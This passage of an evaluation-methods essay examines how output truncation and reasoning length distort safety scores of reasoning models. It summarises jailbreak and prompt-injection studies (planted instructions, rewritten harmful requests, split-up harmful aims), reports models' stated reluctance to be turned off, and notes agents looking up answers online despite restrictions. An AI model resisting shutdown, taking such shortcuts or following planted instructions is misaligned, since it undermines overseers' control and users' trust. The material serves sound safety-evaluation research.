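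Verma recommends choosing the cap on a separate set of prompts. The evaluator raises the cap until the truncation rate is close to zero and the score is within a preset distance of its plateau, then repeats this for each model, task and reasoning mode. When comparing two checkpoints, it makes sense to choose the cap using harmful prompts and the checkpoint that writes more, then use that cap for both.

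#### Rerunning only the truncated outputs

Rerunning only the outputs that hit the cap takes less compute than rerunning everything. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, a study of seven reasoning models answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the 15,385 original runs had a limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers selected 416 runs, nearly all of which had hit the limit, for a rerun with a limit of 64,000. The reruns produced 408 usable outputs, and 341 of those contained a valid answer.

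They warn that the combined data are not a sample under a uniform limit of 64,000 tokens, because each rerun starts from the beginning instead of continuing the old output. Suppose the model's output to some request exceeds 32,000 tokens with probability *p* and always finishes within 64,000. Under a uniform limit of 64,000, a share *p* of the outputs would exceed 32,000 tokens. With selective reruns, an output that long enters the data only if the original and the rerun both exceed 32,000, which happens with probability *p*².

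If *p* is 30%, long outputs make up 9% of the final data when they should make up 30%. Say that long outputs are harmful 60% of the time and short ones 10% of the time. Then the true violation rate is

$$0.30 \times 60\% + 0.70 \times 10\% = 25\%$$

but the selective reruns give

$$0.09 \times 60\% + 0.91 \times 10\% = 14.5\%$$

Dropping the long outputs would have given 10%, so the reruns remove only part of the error. They would remove all of it only if every request either always or never produced a long output.

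If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can use less compute than a full rerun by feeding the unfinished text back into the model and continuing from the cut under the same sampling settings. Since the model writes one token at a time, this is equivalent to having set a higher cap at the start. It isn't possible with a commercial model that hides its reasoning, so the evaluator has to rerun every prompt under the new cap.

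#### Switching reasoning off

An evaluator could also prevent truncation by turning off reasoning, but this changes what the evaluation measures. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a comparison of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using problems from a mathematics competition. With reasoning off, the model's score was 10.0% before training and 26.7% after. With reasoning on, it was 45.8% before and 22.2% after. Verma attributes most of the apparent gain to the way the answers were extracted. Whatever the cause, results with reasoning off can't replace missing answers from the reasoning mode that people will use.

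### Forcing an answer from the partial reasoning

When a reasoning trace reaches its limit, the evaluator can close it and make the model answer, so that every prompt yields a decision. If the product handles long reasoning the same way, its users will also get forced answers, so those are the right ones to score. Ri and colleagues had to force under 1% of the answers from their unmodified models, which can hardly have affected their results.

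Lower limits reduce accuracy substantially. Wang, Xue and colleagues stopped their seven models after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and forced an answer from those that had not finished. Average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 76.9% with full reasoning. It was 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens and 76.8% with a limit of 16,000.

They also gave the unfinished traces to Jev, a model that chooses among listed options without writing any text. On 6,500 traces cut at 1,500 tokens, the reasoning models' own forced answers were right 56.4% of the time, and Jev's choices 64.8%. The answers drawn from the same unfinished reasoning differed noticeably depending on which model chose them, so it is hard to argue that the traces already contained either set of answers.

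In a safety evaluation, a forced answer might be one that the model would never have reached. A trace can contain 2,000 tokens of planning for a helpful reply before it mentions that the account belongs to a neighbour. The method of forcing an answer could also affect the result. Wang, Xue and colleagues told some of their models that their reasoning had been cut off and asked for an answer in a fixed format. For others, they closed the trace and added "Answer:" for the model to complete. Adding "Answer:" works for multiple-choice questions, but after a harmful request it might make the model more likely to comply. An evaluator who uses forced answers should report how many there were and how often they were harmful, separately from the other answers.

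### Judging the partial text

A truncated answer that contains working instructions for breaking into an account is harmful, whatever the model might have added later. This is a good reason to have a judge read truncated answers. But a judge can establish that a truncated answer is harmful much more easily than that it is safe.

A judge may also classify an output differently because it is cut off. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, used a language model to separate real answers from broken text, such as endless repetition or unfilled placeholders. Some outputs ended at 150 tokens, and the judge could easily have mistaken a sentence that stops halfway for broken text. In one version of the prompt, they therefore explained the token limit and told the judge not to treat truncation as a defect and to ignore unclosed brackets and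 quotation marks.

That instruction is worth copying, but it addresses only the form of an output, not its harmfulness. A legal preamble that breaks off is real text whether the next paragraph would have been a refusal or a list of steps. A judge of harmfulness would need a label such as "undetermined" for these cases. If its only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", it will probably label most of these fragments safe.

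The judge also has to distinguish reasoning from answers. In Verma's run with reasoning on and a cap of 256 tokens, no output reached an answer, yet the accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. A safety judge could make the same kind of error if it treats unfinished reasoning as an answer.

### Bounds on the missing answers

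The evaluator can also avoid guessing what the missing answers would have been. Scoring all the unfinished outputs as safe gives the lowest violation rate that the data allow, and scoring them all as harmful gives the highest. With *t* for the truncation rate and *v* for the violation rate among finished outputs, as before, the rate *V* that the model would have had if it had finished every output must satisfy

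$$(1-t)\,v \;\le\; V \;\le\; (1-t)\,v + t$$

The interval's width equals the truncation rate. In the illustration, the interval runs from 19.6% to 21.6% for the earlier checkpoint and from 14% to 44% for the later one.

To bound the change between the two checkpoints, we have to combine opposite ends of their ranges. The largest possible fall is from 21.6% to 14%, and the largest possible rise is from 19.6% to 44%. Training may therefore have lowered the violation rate by up to 7.6 points or raised it by up to 24.4. Scoring both checkpoints by the same rule gave a narrower range earlier, from −5.6 to +22.4 points, but that assumes their unfinished outputs are alike. They may differ if, for example, the earlier checkpoint gets cut off mostly while it complies and the later one mostly while it deliberates.

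If all unfinished outputs are counted as safe, missing answers could explain a fall in the violation rate unless it is larger than the *later* checkpoint's truncation rate, or a rise unless it is larger than the *earlier* checkpoint's truncation rate. Here the apparent fall is 5.6 points, far smaller than the later checkpoint's 30% truncation rate, so missing answers could explain all of it. Ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty.

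There are two ways to learn more from bounds this wide. One is to work out how many of the missing answers would have to be harmful for a conclusion to hold. The later checkpoint is certainly safer than the earlier one if fewer than about 19% of its unfinished outputs would have been harmful, and certainly less safe if more than about 25% would have been. Since 20% of its finished outputs were harmful, and truncated outputs tend to be worse than finished ones, I think the later checkpoint is more likely to be less safe than safer, though this is still a guess.

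The other way is to read the fragments. If 90 of the later checkpoint's 300 unfinished outputs already contain harmful instructions in the answer, that checkpoint's lower bound rises from 14% to 23%, which is above the earlier checkpoint's upper bound of 21.6%. Training then raised the violation rate by at least 1.4 percentage points, however the other 210 outputs would have ended.

Results from Deveci and colleagues illustrate the bounds with real data. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes every truncated answer was scored as wrong. It also combines accuracies averaged over three runs of the trained model with truncation rates from one of those runs.

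| Test | Accuracy before and after | Truncated before and after | Gain, all questions | Gain, both finished | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4%, 79.8% | 6.6%, 1.5% | +5.4 | +1.9 | −1.2 to +6.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2%, 78.5% | 13.5%, 6.6% | +5.3 | +2.1 | −8.2 to +11.9 |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 48.3%, 50.9% | 11.6%, 7.1% | +2.6 | +1.1 | −9.0 to +9.7 |

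The bounds allow a loss in all three tests, but the science gain is still fairly believable. For it to vanish, the untrained model would have had to solve at least 82% of the questions on which it ran out of tokens, which seems unlikely if those were the hard ones. The gain in mixed reasoning is quite doubtful, because 22% could have been enough to erase it.

### Which rule to use

How much truncation is acceptable depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A truncation rate of 1% is negligible next to a 10-point change in the violation rate, but it is larger than the 0.7-point gap between two checkpoints with violation rates of 0.5% and 1.2%.

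**When truncation is near zero**, meaning that the change passes the test above by a wide margin, the evaluator can score the outputs as they are and report the truncation rates beside the scores. Any other scoring rule would show the change going in the same direction.

**When truncation is moderate and similar for both checkpoints**, the evaluator should raise the cap for both and either continue the unfinished outputs or rerun all the prompts. The uncertainty from truncation doesn't cancel out when the rates are similar. If 10% of each checkpoint's outputs are cut off, the possible values for the change in the harmful share span 20 percentage points. If a higher cap is impractical, the next best option is to report the harmful, safe and unfinished shares, have a judge look for harm in the fragments, and give the bounds on the change.

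When truncation rates differ between checkpoints, a single score for each is misleading under any rule that doesn't recover the missing answers. The evaluator should first separate out the outputs stuck in a loop, which may never finish even under a higher cap, and then raise the cap until the checkpoint that writes more can finish the rest. If the rates still differ, the evaluator should claim that training made the model safer or less safe only if the bounds on the change have the same sign. The evaluator can still report what users would receive under a particular cap, as long as they name the cap and don't draw conclusions about the model's disposition.

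## How measured safety changes with the amount of reasoning

Even when the token cap is high enough for every output to finish, the amount of reasoning could affect the safety score. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to identify a request as harmful, but also more opportunity to produce a justification for helping. If either effect is strong, two checkpoints that naturally reason at different lengths will get different scores partly because of length.

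Experimental results differ on which effect is stronger. In some experiments, more reasoning made models much safer, while in others it made little difference or made them less safe.

### Why long reasoning and harmful answers can go together

Comparing how often harmful answers follow long and short traces is an unreliable way to measure how reasoning length affects safety, because the prompt affects both the length and the outcome. For example, in *RAPO*, a paper on a safety training method, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, three sets of harmful prompts, ranging from plain requests to requests wrapped in code or logic puzzles. The last two columns show how much of the reasoning concerned safety.

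| Prompts | Average reasoning | Attack success rate | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 371 tokens | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| Indirect | 712 tokens | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| Complex | 1,096 tokens | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

A request hidden in a logic puzzle takes longer to work through and is also harder to recognize as harmful, so reasoning length and harm would rise together even if neither affected the other. The first two columns of numbers alone therefore don't show that long reasoning makes the model more harmful.

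Wei and colleagues conclude instead that the model does too little safety reasoning on complex prompts, since refusals contain a larger share of it at every level of complexity. This is a correlation too. A model that is already going to refuse will tend to write about why the request is harmful, so the safety reasoning may result from the decision rather than cause it. The share also falls on complex prompts partly because the traces are longer. Multiplying the share by the average trace length gives roughly 200 tokens of safety reasoning in a refusal of a plain request and 270 in a refusal of a complex one.

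Comparing several responses to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts, but a long response can still be a result of an error rather than its cause. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with trivial counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With the largest amount of irrelevant material, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. The drop disappeared when they instead asked the model for more or less reasoning. Presumably R1 kept reasoning on the attempts that had already gone wrong.

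More reasoning can appear to make a model safer when responses are compared by the amount of reasoning requested, but less safe when they are compared by the amount the model produced. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) studied two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the researchers requested more reasoning. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in responses of median length. Many of these long traces seem to have been unproductive loops.

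To measure how reasoning length affects measured safety, researchers have to change the length themselves. They can request more effort, cut the trace short and force an answer, or stop the model from ending its trace. Each method changes more than length, because researchers don't control how the model uses extra effort, and forced text may differ from anything it would normally write.

### Where more reasoning helped

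In most of the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, the correct behaviour was unambiguous. One prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and answer an arithmetic question, while the text between the tags was meant to make it answer 42. The attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened when the model had to answer a question using a web page into which the researchers had inserted rogue instructions.

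In a few settings, the attacks became more successful as reasoning increased and only later became less successful. One such attack planted text that told the model to multiply the correct answer by seven. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model could not follow the attacker's instructions. A low harm score can therefore reflect incompetence, and a little more reasoning can raise the score.

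Their results for harmful requests were mixed. They combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses to each request. This average improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But another model that could rewrite a request up to 25 times soon succeeded at every level of reasoning.

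Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to the grading. The rewritten requests often contained no sign of bad intent, so answering them may not have broken the model's rules, but the grader compared the answers with the original requests. In a related test, the grader counted a general overview of how people used to plagiarize academic work as a violation. This explanation is plausible, but it means the test shows only that reasoning doesn't help by this grader's standard, not whether it helps against such rewrites.

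The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Requested level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
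| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level is clearly the weakest. The differences among the higher levels are less clear, because levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts and levels 3 to 5 are almost identical in the last row. The last row also doesn't use the same prompts for every level. Level 1 was tested on the prompts that had succeeded against level 5, and level 5 on the prompts that had succeeded against level 1. If a prompt has to be stronger to succeed against level 5, part of the fall from 36% to 19% comes from the prompts rather than the reasoning.

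Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split harmful aims into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and scattered them through unrelated text from books. The prompt ended with a neutral request to describe the complete procedure. They varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's two open-weight models and measured the share of safe responses.

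| Model and length of the surrounding text | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

The reasoning traces suggest why effort mattered so much. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning, about 50 words, and in 72.7% of its responses it put the fragments together without recognizing that the result was harmful. At high effort it averaged 3,884 characters, and the rate of this failure fell to 13.0%. The model could almost always reconstruct harmless aims split up in the same way, so comprehension was probably not the problem.

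These differences are large enough to change a ranking. Fu and colleagues compared 15 models, apparently running GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. GPT-OSS-120B ranks ninth when their results for split-up aims in the longest texts are averaged. If the other models' results stayed the same, it would have ranked fourteenth at low effort and third at high effort.

However, a response counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it a 5 on a 1-to-5 scale of how fully it served the harmful aim. Partial help therefore counted as safe, and an unfinished answer probably would too. Fu and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal at the different effort levels, so part of the improvement could be a general reluctance to answer. A later test of GPT-OSS-20B gives some reason to suspect this.

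### Where more reasoning made little difference

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to repeat part of the OpenAI work. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens and used budget forcing, which ends the reasoning trace when it reaches the budget and adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop sooner.

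More reasoning helped the models ignore instructions hidden in a document. QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored about 35% of them with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It also kept a secret contained in its instructions more often, improving from about 60% to 80%. But refusal rates for ordinary harmful requests barely changed with more reasoning. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

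To explain the difference, Wu and colleagues point out that the prompt in the hidden-instruction test explicitly told the model not to follow instructions found in the document. With more reasoning, the model could return to that rule and apply it. The harmful requests came without such a rule, and many of them were ambiguous. This explanation fits the results from o1, but neither team tested it directly by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without a written policy.

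Ri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of the same name, SORRY-Bench, and it refused about 50% of the requests, compared with 70% in Wu and colleagues' evaluation. This gap is far larger than any change that Wu and colleagues produced by varying the reasoning budget. The two teams used different judges and sampling settings, and perhaps different versions of the prompts.

They also checked the reasoning traces separately from the answers, and here longer reasoning looked consistently worse. On harmful requests, the share of traces free of unsafe content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. There is a simple reason to expect this. If each token has a probability *p* of introducing unsafe content, the probability that a trace of *L* tokens contains some is

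$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If every token had an independent 0.01% chance of containing something a judge would flag as unsafe, the chance of at least one flag would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't carry equal and independent risks, but a longer text gives a judge more chances to find something unsafe. An evaluator who grades the reasoning trace as well as the answer could therefore conclude that a checkpoint became less safe just because its reasoning got longer, even if its answers stayed the same.

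Results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret. In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues at the company HydroX AI forced the model to begin with reasoning and compared output caps of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens. HydroX's own judge model scored the safety of each output from 0 to 1. Short outputs tended to score lower, but the pattern depended on the type of attack. Longer outputs were safer against some jailbreaks, while safety declined beyond 512 tokens for prompts written in a cipher or in several languages.

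These caps applied to the whole output, not only to the reasoning. R1 can easily use up 256 tokens before it begins to answer, so the short condition probably contains many blank or partial answers, though Li and colleagues don't report how many. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of having room to finish the answer.

Truncation also undermines Li and colleagues' claim that the model shifts from structured reasoning to direct answers in longer outputs. They based this on reasoning making up a smaller share of longer outputs, a pattern that truncation alone would produce. For example, a hypothetical model might always write 600 tokens of reasoning and then a 400-token answer. Reasoning would make up 100% of its output with a cap of 256 or 512 tokens and 60% with a cap of 8,000, even though the model behaves the same way each time. Li and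 colleagues propose adjusting the cap to the type of attack, but their evidence is too weak to support this.

### Whether reasoning changes the decision

Ri and colleagues studied when a model settles on refusing or complying. They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning trace. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Knowing only which token came first was almost no help in predicting the outcome.

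This shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that it is fixed before the model reasons. Some prompts are obviously harmful, and a classifier can learn which kinds of prompts a model usually refuses. The reasoning might still cause each refusal.

Their next experiment changed the traces. For each prompt they sampled 8 traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its natural length, and sampled 8 final answers from every cut. If *q* is the share of those 8 answers that refuse, then

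$$\text{continuation variance} = \text{average of } 4q(1-q)$$

where the average runs over the traces. The value is 0 when all 8 answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875. Ri and colleagues found values below 0.2 for all four models after only 20% of the trace, and lower values after that. For comparison, the average would be 0.2 if four fifths of the cut traces always led to the same decision and the other fifth led to an even split.

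They conclude that reasoning mostly follows from a decision made at the beginning. The variance alone doesn't establish this, because it measures only whether answers from the same cut agree. Suppose a trace leads to compliance every time when cut at 20% and to refusal every time when complete. The variance would be zero at both points, even though the later reasoning had reversed the decision. Low variance could also mean that most prompts were easy to classify. The conclusion therefore depends on their other tests, which compare the decisions at different lengths.

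In one comparison, Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it and recorded the majority decision. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same decision, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. No model improved on both kinds. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally became more compliant with reasoning, so they refused fewer harmless requests but helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B became less compliant. A majority vote can hide small shifts, so the researchers also counted every change in the refusal rate. The conclusion largely held, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

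Fu and colleagues found an improvement in the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. If reasoning makes the model more reluctant in general, some of its extra refusals of hidden harmful aims may come with extra refusals of harmless requests.

Ri and colleagues also varied the reasoning length more finely, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. To shorten the reasoning, they cut each trace at a fraction of its natural length and forced an answer. To lengthen it, they blocked the marker that ends the trace, so the model had to keep writing until it used up an extra budget. Up to the natural length, more reasoning made most of the models more compliant with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B again became less compliant. Extending the reasoning beyond its natural length had little effect.

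Forced extension is a good way to test whether a given model behaves differently when someone makes it continue, but it is a poor way to predict the effect of training a model to reason for longer. A model forced to continue after it has finished may just repeat itself, whereas a model that has learned to write longer traces may use the extra length to check its assumptions.

Reasoning that looks like deliberation often had no measurable effect on the refusal rate. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched sides at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of the switches, the refusal rate didn't change significantly, though samples of this size could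 have missed shifts of around 10 percentage points.

The text of the trace still matters. When Ri and colleagues started each trace with "Let's think about safety first", Olmo's attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. Adding this phrase changed the outcome far more than extending the reasoning at the end. Like the safety training method ThinkSafe, the phrase mainly made the model more cautious in general.

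In a supplementary analysis, Ri and colleagues compare Phi-4-Reasoning with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the same model after additional reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In both, the internal signal that separates refusals from compliance is strong at the start of the trace, weak in the middle and strong again at the end. The extra training doesn't seem to have moved the safety decision into the middle of the reasoning. This is a single pair of models, and the measure doesn't show whether the violation rate changed. All the models in the study are fairly small by current standards, and Ri and colleagues caution that larger ones might behave differently.

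### Stated wishes to keep running

Reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. Besides counting questions, Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes that could matter for advanced AI. One set is about how the model feels about being turned off. In a typical question, its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to choose whether it is okay with that.

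As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being turned off. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop but also questioned whether this was a real preference.

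This is not strong evidence that reasoning makes models less safe. Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because its trends were clear, while most of the other sets showed flat or noisy results. When researchers examine many combinations of models and questions, a few trends can appear by chance, so the result for Claude Sonnet 4 needs to be replicated with new questions. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may also be a poor predictor of what it would do to avoid being turned off.

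They controlled reasoning length by asking for a particular budget and adding phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". The models reasoned for longer when asked, but the actual length only loosely matched the requested length. The wording of the request also changed along with the length, which affects the interpretation because the wording might itself encourage more introspective answers.

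Some models also became less accepting of changes to their goals when reasoning was switched on, but changed little as the reasoning got longer. Comparing only "off" and "on" would wrongly suggest that each additional token of reasoning has an effect.

### What could explain the different results

Results differ partly because the tasks differ. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it can tell instructions apart from other text, a rule exists, the model knows the rule, and it can apply the rule to an unfamiliar case. They say their results show that more reasoning helps with the last condition, but that the results don't address the other three. This fits the large gains when a prompt tells the model to ignore planted instructions, and the small gains when a harmful request is ambiguous and no rule in the prompt settles how to respond.

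The prompts in the long-context study didn't state a rule either, yet more reasoning effort made responses much safer. The model had to recognize that the fragments together formed a harmful request. When the researchers put the complete request into the text, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely at least 98% of the time, even at medium effort. It already tended to refuse such requests and needed the reasoning only to recognize them. More reasoning probably helps most when a model would refuse a request once it understood it but has to work out what is being asked, and helps little when the model understands a plain request and is willing to comply.

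The tested lengths also matter. Wu and colleagues tested SORRY-Bench with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, but Wei and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B used an average of only 596 tokens on plain requests from the same benchmark. If the larger models have similar natural lengths on these requests, most of Wu and colleagues' range comes from forcing models to reason for longer than they naturally would, and Ri and colleagues also found little change when they did this. The low effort setting in the long-context study left room for only a few sentences, and we should expect a steeper curve when the reasoning is much shorter than the task requires. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wu and colleagues found little change even when they cut the reasoning to 100 tokens.

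The choice of model may matter even more. All the clear improvements on harmful requests described here came from OpenAI's o1 models and its two GPT-OSS models. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B generally refused more when it reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues published an o1 trace that begins with a reminder to comply with OpenAI's policies. More reasoning will probably make a model stricter if it has learned to consult a policy as it reasons, but may make it more helpful with harmful problems if it has mainly learned to reason about how to solve the user's problem. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies trained the same model both ways.

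If the guess is right, the effect of reasoning length measured on one checkpoint may not hold for a later one, because reinforcement learning for capability may change how a model uses its reasoning as well as how much it writes. An evaluator who finds no effect of length on the earlier checkpoint therefore can't rule out that longer traces explain the later checkpoint's higher violation rate. Each checkpoint needs its own measurements at several reasoning lengths, including its natural length, on both harmful and harmless requests.

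## What it means to compare models at equal inference compute

Researchers often try to make comparisons fair by giving both checkpoints the same inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its outputs. They might equalize a limit, a setting, the amount of text generated or the money spent, and two checkpoints can be equal on one of these and far apart on another. In the earlier example, one checkpoint reasons for about 800 tokens on a harmful request and a later one for about 3,000. The numbers in this section's worked examples are also invented. Researchers answer a slightly different question depending on how they equalize these two checkpoints.

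### The same token cap

Equal caps are the easiest to arrange, but they equalize only the maximum output length, and they can cut off one checkpoint far more often than the other. The ranking can also depend on which cap the evaluator chooses. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a common cap of about 32,000 output tokens for its main tests, then reran four reasoning configurations with caps between 8,000 and 128,000. Scores and rankings could change with the cap, so the paper presents its main results as capability under a common budget rather than each model's maximum capability.

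The same token cap may allow different amounts of text on different models. Anthropic warns in its developer guide *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* that this model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cap of 4,096 tokens on Sonnet 5 therefore holds roughly as much text as a cap of 3,150 did on Sonnet 4.6. Checkpoints from one training run normally share a tokenizer, but successive products may not.

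### The same effort label

Some researchers treat an effort label like "medium" as the same condition for every model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, accepts comparisons between models only at the same effort level, on the grounds that comparing each model at its own best level can make extra effort look like extra capability.

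Two models set to the same effort level may not do the same amount of reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* says that a given level produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also rates Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as roughly equal in intelligence to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. For benchmarking, it advises matching models by the length of reasoning they actually produce rather than by the name of the level. An evaluator who ran two models at "medium" could find a difference in violation rates that came only from a difference in what "medium" means.

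Some models do not distinguish between all the effort levels they offer. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, notes that Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high" and that GLM 5.3 Flash treats both "low" and "medium" as "high". A comparison of GLM 5.3 Flash with another model, both set to "low", would therefore compare high effort with low effort.

A different effort label may also change very little. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the average length of reasoning on arithmetic problems was almost the same at every effort level for both models tested. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions. Higher effort made the model more likely to reason at all, but there was no sign that it reasoned more deeply when it did. Even at maximum effort, it reasoned in only 21.8% of the English samples.

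A model's effort setting can change what it does as well as how much it writes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks whose project history could reveal the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. The weights were the same throughout. If "high" means more work for one checkpoint than for another, an evaluator who compares how often they take such shortcuts at that setting could wrongly conclude that training made the model more inclined to take them.

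### The same number of tokens

Matching the tokens that the models actually use avoids the problem with labels, but it is better to count only the reasoning tokens. The total also includes the answer, and its length depends on whether the model complies. Suppose two checkpoints both reason for 800 tokens, write 50 tokens when they refuse and write 1,500 when they comply. The checkpoint that complies 40% of the time averages 1,430 tokens per output, and the one that complies 10% of the time averages 995. To equalize the totals, the evaluator would have to give the safer checkpoint another 435 tokens of reasoning, although the two already reason for equally long.

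Checkpoints with the same average reasoning length can also distribute their reasoning differently across requests. One might use 1,000 tokens on every request, while another uses 200 on plainly harmful requests and 1,800 on disguised ones. If reasoning helps most with disguised requests, as it did when Fu and colleagues split harmful aims into fragments, the second checkpoint has an advantage that the averages don't show. That advantage could be seen as an unequal condition or a useful skill, as discussed below. Either way, the evaluator should look at reasoning lengths prompt by prompt.

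### The same operations, time or money

Two models of the same size can use very different amounts of computation if only one of them reasons at length, a point that *Scale or Reason?* (2025) makes against comparisons by size. One remedy is to count arithmetic operations. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) estimates the operations needed for one token as

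$$f(L) = 2N + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *L* is the number of tokens already in its context. The other symbols are the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer and the size of each head. The first term is the compute for multiplying by the model's weights, which is the same for every token. The second is the compute for attention over the earlier tokens, which grows with *L*.

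In a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads of size 128, a token that follows 1,000 others takes about 16.6 billion operations, and a token that follows 30,000 others takes about 33.7 billion. One output of 30,000 tokens therefore needs almost 50% more operations than ten outputs of 3,000 tokens each. The operations that grow with the number of preceding tokens matter much less at a few thousand tokens, so two checkpoints of the same model with short traces use nearly equal operations when they generate equal numbers of tokens.

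Matching models on time or money can mislead more seriously. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared small reasoning models with copies whose weights were stored less precisely, using 8 bits per number instead of 16. The copies ran faster. One wrote 2,048 reasoning tokens in 19.1 seconds, while the original took 14.9 seconds to write 1,024. Balaji and colleagues treat these times as similar, and the two models' safety scores were only 1.4% apart. At equal reasoning lengths, the 8-bit copies scored 3% to 7% lower on safety. A comparison at roughly equal time would have hidden that loss, because the copy made up for it by reasoning for twice as many tokens. The evidence is weak, since the test had only 60 prompts with one answer to each and these differences amount to a handful of prompts at most, but it shows how comparisons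 at equal time and at equal reasoning length can give different results.

Equal spending doesn't ensure that both models reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning switched off as at low effort. Without reasoning, the agent made an average of 21.5 calls to the model per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and most of the money was spent on processing the growing history again with each call.

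### Each model at its default

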